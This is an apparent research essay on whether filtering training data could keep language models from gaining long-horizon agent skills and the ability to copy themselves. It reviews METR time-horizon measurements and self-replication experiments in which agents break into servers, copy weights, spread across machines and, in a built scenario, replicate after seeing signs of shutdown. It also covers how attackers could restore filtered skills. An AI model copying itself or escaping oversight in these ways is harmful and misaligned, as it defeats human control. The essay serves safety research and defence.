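The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It runs agents on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The agent is usually several times faster than the human.

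| Model | 50% time horizon | Measurement published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About one work week | November 2026 |

Cotra (2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Faisal (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal adds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

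The recent time horizons are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks in the set. METR added longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), but most of the human times for those tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single value.

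Under the formula, a small improvement in reliability per step could produce this growth. If a step is one minute of human work, GPT-5's horizon corresponds to a reliability of 99.5% per step, and a horizon of a 40-hour week corresponds to 99.97%. To keep a model at two hours instead of a week, a filter would have to keep its reliability per step about half a percentage point lower, even after someone trained the model further.

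The speed of the growth also makes general text an unlikely cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. The supply of project plans and books on strategy can hardly have changed in that time.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard rate. This means that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third as long:

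ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, 80% horizons would be three times shorter than 50% horizons. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that they were four to six times shorter. Success therefore drops faster on short tasks, and more slowly on long ones, than it would if the risk were constant. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

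Zhao shows that success rates alone cannot support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks. An agent with the same one-hour success rate but a single half-life would complete 22% of two-hour tasks. This agent completes 44%, because it already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so doubling the length adds few failures. The risk of failure per minute appears to fall over time even though it is constant within every task.

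Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. In the example, both are 44%. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five leading models in the first release, the results pointed to a risk that rises during a task. In the later release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that separate runs are independent and that a long task behaves like an extended short one, which METR's data cannot confirm.

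### Following a plan that somebody else has made

Sinha and colleagues lengthened the same task while giving each model all the knowledge it needed and removing the need to plan. They provided a list of common words with a number assigned to each. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Almost all the models, including the small ones, got the first step right nearly every time, but the larger models went much longer without a mistake. Even the best of this group, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

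Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes influenced them. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. A fully correct record restored much of the lost accuracy. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, managed 432.

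A filter on planning text would not have caused any of these failures, and the models overcame them without learning anything new about planning. This supports the view that models mainly need to make fewer mistakes to complete longer tasks. But Sinha and colleagues deliberately supplied the plan, and adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so the result cannot show that planning is unimportant.

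### Evidence for a separate skill

If long tasks required an additional skill, difficulty might rise sharply at some length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared difficulty for AI with human working time across 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but increased fairly steadily at longer lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks over half an hour could need something extra, such as planning, but the steady increase fits an accumulation of mistakes at least as well.

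Tasks without clear feedback provide better evidence that planning is a separate skill. Kwa and colleagues found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. The newer agents still struggled when they got no feedback on their progress, or when they had to seek out information nobody had mentioned. Faisal describes similar weaknesses in METR's November tests, where models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Planning includes deciding what is worth doing, and an agent can do that badly even if it is very reliable at individual steps.

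Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this weakness makes METR's figures a poor guide to real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives OpenAI's own figure as about 16 minutes and Google's as about 9. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Under a constant hazard rate, if 15% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be a little over a quarter as long as it would be if all were possible. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but would have to be more common to explain all of it.

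The success of OpenAI's agents also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finished 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models. This suggests that agents rely a good deal on subject-specific knowledge, so a developer may find it easier to withhold competence in one dangerous field than to withhold planning in general.

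Even if judgement is a separate skill, nobody has identified the text that teaches it. Current models have been trained on vast amounts of text about projects and strategy, but their judgement remains weak. Filtering out that text could weaken it further, but might also remove material that never taught the skill.

### Leaving out the training that makes agents

A developer has a better chance of withholding agentic skill by leaving out agent training than by filtering pretraining data. It makes or buys most of the trajectories it uses for that training, so it doesn't need a classifier to find them. History, medicine and literature stay in the pretraining corpus. The released model could still answer questions, translate, explain and write short programs, but it would be worse at carrying out tasks on its own.

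Training environments are even easier to withhold. Each one needs a task, an isolated computer to attempt it on and a way to check the result. According to Kimi, Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, which required work on the isolated computers, on scheduling attempts and on checking the quality of the environments. Moonshot added this stage to an existing model, K3, so a company can release a model without it. Yandex's gains from a late stage of training on worked reasoning and agent trajectories suggest that leaving out such material can make a large difference.

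An attacker could not easily make up for the filtering by training the model on long tasks straight away. A model that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 0.1% chance of completing a 693-step task, and less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If all eight fail, the usual form of reinforcement learning gives the model nothing to learn from. Each attempt would also be long and therefore expensive.

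### What outsiders can add back

However, the attacker can start with shorter tasks. The same model completes a 69-step task half the time, which gives the attacker plenty of successes and failures to train it on. If training raises its reliability to 99.5% per step, it can complete 138 steps half the time, and the attacker can move on to longer tasks. This works less well if long tasks need judgement that the model can't learn from short ones, but the approach is plausible for programming and other work that software can check.

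Outsiders can also have another company's agent perform tasks and train the filtered model on records of its work. For coding, they may not need to, because hundreds of thousands of such records are already public and fine-tuning on them takes little compute. Fewer records may be available for other kinds of work. The other agent's skill also limits what this training can restore, until somebody offers a better agent.

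Removing agent data also leaves most of a model's reliability intact. A developer would still want the model to reason well, write correct code and check its answers, and training for those purposes reduces the mistakes that end long tasks. Filtering may therefore withhold familiarity with tools more than the ability to sustain a long task. To withhold more of that ability, the developer would have to give up some of the reasoning and programming skill that makes the model useful in conversation.

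### The commercial price

Agents are a large part of what AI companies now sell. Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro opened with coding, financial research and other agentic work, and compared the model with closed rivals on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that use a command line. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that the company wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

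Sinha and colleagues note that employers often pay people for their time, so the economic value of an agent may depend on how long a task it can complete. If so, a developer that withheld long-horizon skills would lose the most valuable part of its product. It would also gain little safety by acting alone, because both customers and people who wanted an agent for a harmful purpose would download a rival's model.

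If all developers of strong open-weight models agreed to hold back, they would avoid this, because none of them would lose customers to the others. But the larger the market they left unserved, the more any one company could earn by breaking the agreement, and a company that never joined could enter the market too.

A company could lose fewer users by offering the full agent only through its own servers and publishing the weights of a version without agent training. Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material, so making two versions is practical. Users who need to run an agent on their own machines would still go elsewhere. The hosted agent would also be a convenient source of training data for the open version, since customers could record its work.

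### Joining short tasks together

A model that can only manage short tasks might still complete a long one if outside software divides the work, gives the model one piece at a time and stores the results. This is easy when the pieces don't depend on each other. METR, for example, does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could work on them separately. Withholding long-horizon skills therefore gives no protection against harmful work of this kind, such as writing deceptive messages to thousands of people.

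When the pieces depend on each other, dividing the work does not help by itself. Ten pieces of 69 steps contain as many chances to fail as one task of 690 steps. The advantage comes from checking each piece and repeating it if it fails. If a model completes a piece with probability q and may try r times, the chance of completing all m pieces is

P = (1 − (1 − q)ʳ)ᵐ

With q = 0.5 and up to ten attempts at each of ten pieces, the model would have a 99% chance of completing them all. The same model would complete the undivided task about 0.1% of the time. It would need only about two attempts per piece on average, so retrying would roughly double the computation.

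This calculation assumes that the software recognises every failure and that each retry has an independent chance of success. METR's results cast doubt on the second assumption. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of ten pieces had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the model, it could complete all ten in only 1.7% of cases, however often it retried. Smaller pieces would help if the model could do more of them, but somebody has to work out how to divide the work that finely.

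The software also needs a plan, which a person or a more capable model could write. Sinha and colleagues showed that a model can carry out steps it did not choose. Starting each piece in a new session might make the weaker model more accurate, because it would no longer see its earlier mistakes. Strong agents can benefit from a similar division of labour. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro improved a simulated human body until it could walk for 11.2 seconds, and the work took 167 missions and 420 independent reviews.

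Chaining is least useful when nobody can write the plan in advance. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Outside software can record those attempts, but the model still has to interpret them and choose the next step.

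## Could filtering withhold self-replication skills?

Self-replication is a long task, but evaluators have already identified its main parts, so a developer might not need to withhold planning in general. If one part depends on specialised knowledge, a filter could remove that knowledge without affecting the model's other abilities.

### The parts of the task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides self-replication into four areas:

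- Obtaining weights means getting hold of the files that contain the model.
- Acquiring resources means getting computers to run on, or the money to rent them.
- Setting up means installing the model on a new computer and getting it to work.
- Persisting means keeping the copy running there.

The 20 groups of tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these groups, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computers, and struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several harder versions of these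 tasks in a row without anyone noticing.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that RepliBench scores its tasks separately and never combines them into one attempt. Some of RepliBench's published scores are also lenient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) scored over 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

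### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested the whole sequence. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on separate replication tasks and concluded that the models could do only a few of them. The Fudan group argued that those tests had failed to bring out what the models could do.

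The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 models in ten trials each. An agent started in one container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine, and had to create a working copy of itself in another by logging in, moving the model and its scaffolding across, installing missing software and starting both programs. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best each succeeded in seven of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in three of its ten trials.

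The main objection is that the researchers gave the agent most of what a real replicator would have to find. Its instructions included the login details, both containers ran on the same physical server, the agent's own files included scripts for starting the model, and nobody tried to stop it. The main experiment tested whether a model could install itself on a computer it was allowed to use, and provides little evidence about whether it could acquire resources or persist.

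But installation is a large part of the task, and the results are evidence against relying on one filter that a developer could easily apply, which is to remove papers and news reports about AI systems escaping or copying themselves. Some of the successful models dated from mid-2024, before the Fudan group had published anything, so they succeeded without training on accounts of these experiments. Success correlated with general ability, at 0.69 for overall scores on a broad public benchmark and about 0.7 for coding and language scores. This is what one would expect if replication draws mainly on skills that the models use for other work.

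### Breaking in and making copies

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step the Fudan group had left out, which was breaking into a server. Their agents then had to copy a model onto the server and get the copy to answer requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B because outsiders can't download Claude. The table shows how far the agents got, excluding runs in which they refused the task.

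| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke in on every attempt, so the improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months came entirely from better copying and setup. A filter on hacking knowledge would not have targeted either skill. But the Qwen models failed to break in on more than a third of their attempts, so weakening their ability to break in further could have made a difference.

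The servers were also deliberately easy targets. Each had a single flaw and no defensive software, and held login details that real applications rarely expose. The agents knew which server to attack. Breaking into well-defended machines would be much harder, so a filter on hacking knowledge might matter more there than these results suggest.

In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copying continued to Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

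Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), have since studied cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, did better. In a simulated network of eight Android devices, it reached all eight in four of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. It reached seven in the other trial, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The same article reports that GLM-5.2 was installing a separate model with eight billion parameters, so the experiment did not show a model copying itself.

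Zhou and Freeman's result for small models seems to conflict with the success of Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade tests, probably because the tasks differed. Palisade's agents copied a model between powerful servers, and the Qwen agents could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the Anthropic experiment was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers used their software to launch the agents and instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's acknowledgement that the open access makes their results an upper bound, and that they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

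The hardware would also slow a replicator down. When the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, it produced 0.39 tokens a second. They expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

University researchers have come closer to building a self-sustaining system. Clark describes their prototype virus in *Import AI 467*. It uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs on those computers' chips while searching for ways to infect others.

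As of late 2026, several models that anyone can download can complete the whole sequence against machines with almost no defences. How well they would do against well-defended machines is much less clear. Developers also now have less reason to publish replication scores. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases.

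### Which parts could a filter target?

Most of the skills in RepliBench's four areas are ordinary system administration. The table separates them from the skills that overlap with intrusion and fraud.

| Part | Ordinary skills | Skills that overlap with intrusion or fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Downloading and moving large files | Taking weights from a protected server |
| Acquiring resources | Earning money, renting computers | Breaking into computers, deceiving identity checks |
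| Setting up | Installing software, fixing errors, starting a service | Almost none |
| Persisting | Restarting after a crash, keeping backups | Hiding from administrators |

A filter has almost nothing to remove for the setup stage of self-replication. 华尔街见闻 describes this stage as the real obstacle, because a model has to deal with unfamiliar hardware, missing drivers, incompatible versions and too little memory. Programmers who try to run a model at home face the same problems, and help with them is a large part of what people want from a coding assistant. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

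Obtaining an open-weight model's weights takes no special skill because the files are public. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from their own machine, although nobody had suggested downloading them.

Some agents could replicate without moving weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built with the framework OpenClaw, whose identity consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files. Such an agent could copy the files to another computer and keep using a model that somebody else hosts. The host could cut off its access, but the agent would have avoided the hardest part of the installation.

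The remaining skills are breaking into systems, hiding and deceiving identity checks. A classifier could find much of the text about breaking in and hiding, because it has a recognisable vocabulary and often comes from specialist sources. Deceiving identity checks is harder to separate from ordinary work, because filling in a form dishonestly takes much the same skill as filling it in honestly.

### Would removing one part break the chain?

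Suppose an agent must get a computer, set up a copy and keep it running, and that it succeeds at these with independent probabilities g, s and k. Its chance of producing a lasting copy is

P = g × s × k

P can never be higher than the lowest of the three, so a filter that makes one part nearly impossible makes the whole chain nearly impossible. Suppose s is 0.8, k is 0.7, and the agent can break into a computer 80% of the time. If a filter reduces that last figure to 5%, P can be at most 5%, unless the agent has another way to get a computer.

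| How the agent gets a computer | P without the filter | P with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Only by breaking in | 45% | 3% |
| By breaking in, or by renting one, which works half the time | 50% | 29% |
| A person provides one | 56% | 56% |

The filter would be most useful against an agent that acts on its own and has no money. It would do nothing against a person who wants a model to spread and provides the first machine, though the copies would still need to find more machines. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues described agents that copied themselves without instructions after finding signs in their files of a planned shutdown, but the researchers had built those scenarios. For now, a person is more likely than a model acting alone to start replication, and that person could also supply whatever the model lacks.

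A document in a model's prompt can supply knowledge that a filter kept out of its training. Zhou and Freeman found a similar effect when small models replicated and left notes for later copies. According to Nolan, success at setting up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. One capable agent, or one person, could write such notes for many weaker models.

Replication also compounds, so even a large fall in the success rate may not stop it. If each copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it, the average number of lasting copies it leaves is

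R = n × P

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time. The filter in the first row of the table would reduce R from about 108 to 7, but the population would still grow quickly. P would have to fall below 0.4% to stop the growth.

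However, few agents would find a new target every hour. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. If a copy found only ten targets before its removal, the same filter would lower R from 4.5 to 0.3, and the population would die out. Filtering could therefore matter a lot when targets are scarce. It would matter less for smaller models, which have more potential targets because they can run on many more machines.

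### Filtering all programming, or only security

In an online discussion of the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, one reader suggested removing everything about programming and hacking from training data, to make it harder for a dangerous model to escape. This would also remove material on the administrative skills that a narrow filter leaves in. The reader thought companies were unlikely to agree, because coding ability is one of the main commercial reasons to build these models.

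Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, is the closest thing to a test. Even after fine-tuning as a coding agent, it would be very poor at replicating itself. Its counterpart trained on modern text would be too, so comparing the two cannot show how much the missing text mattered.

A commenter in the same discussion favoured removing only offensive security knowledge and keeping ordinary software engineering. Many plans for controlling an untrusted AI system rely on computer security, so a model that knew little about attacks might be easier to contain whether or not it could replicate. The commenter admitted that the two kinds of knowledge might be hard to separate, but had expected the same problem with biology.

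This proposal is more realistic, but security overlaps with programming more than dangerous biology overlaps with the rest of science. A programmer needs to recognise a flaw to avoid writing it, and a company that checks its own software wants a model that can find existing flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of exploit tasks after Moonshot removed security material from its later training. Thoroughly filtering the pretraining data might work better, but AISI considers it unclear how precise and effective data filtering can be in practice.

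Progress in AI would also offset the filter's effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of that trend. If a filter halved the length of attack a model could carry out, progress at the estimated rate would make up the difference in under five months, unless the filter also slowed that progress.

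### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have filtered self-replication skills out of a model's training data and then measured how much further training is needed to restore them. Roland and colleagues made cybersecurity knowledge removable, but did not test whether a model without it could still break into computer systems.

A proper test could have five steps:

1. Train four models from scratch. One learns from the full corpus, one from a corpus without offensive security and one from a corpus without programming. The fourth loses a similar amount of unrelated text, to show how much of any effect comes from having less data. The filters apply to every stage of training.
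2. Give all four the same basic training in using tools, so that a formatting error does not look like a missing skill.
3. Test each model in an isolated network on the four parts of replication, on the whole sequence, and on ordinary administrative work.
4. Supply one part at a time, as an accomplice or a manual would, and see which missing parts really stop the model.
5. Fine-tune the filtered models on increasing amounts of data until they match the unfiltered one.

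For the last step, researchers could follow the recovery experiments by Glarou and Jaggi and by Maiwald and colleagues. They would need to test frequently from the start of fine-tuning to catch a fast recovery.

If the unfiltered model replicated in a third of its attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, researchers would also need about 105 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a filter that halved the rate.

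Cost may explain why nobody has done this. Four training runs like the one for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $11 million, and a model that size might still fail at the whole sequence. But researchers could start by testing the parts separately. A nine-billion-parameter model could already set up other models on most hardware, so models not much larger than those in the biology experiments might be enough to test whether any filter affects that skill.

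The fine-tuning data should include both security material and ordinary coding trajectories. If only security material restored the ability to break in, an attacker would have to find or make it, and that difficulty might protect the model for a time. If ordinary coding trajectories were enough, the attacker could use the hundreds of thousands already free to download.
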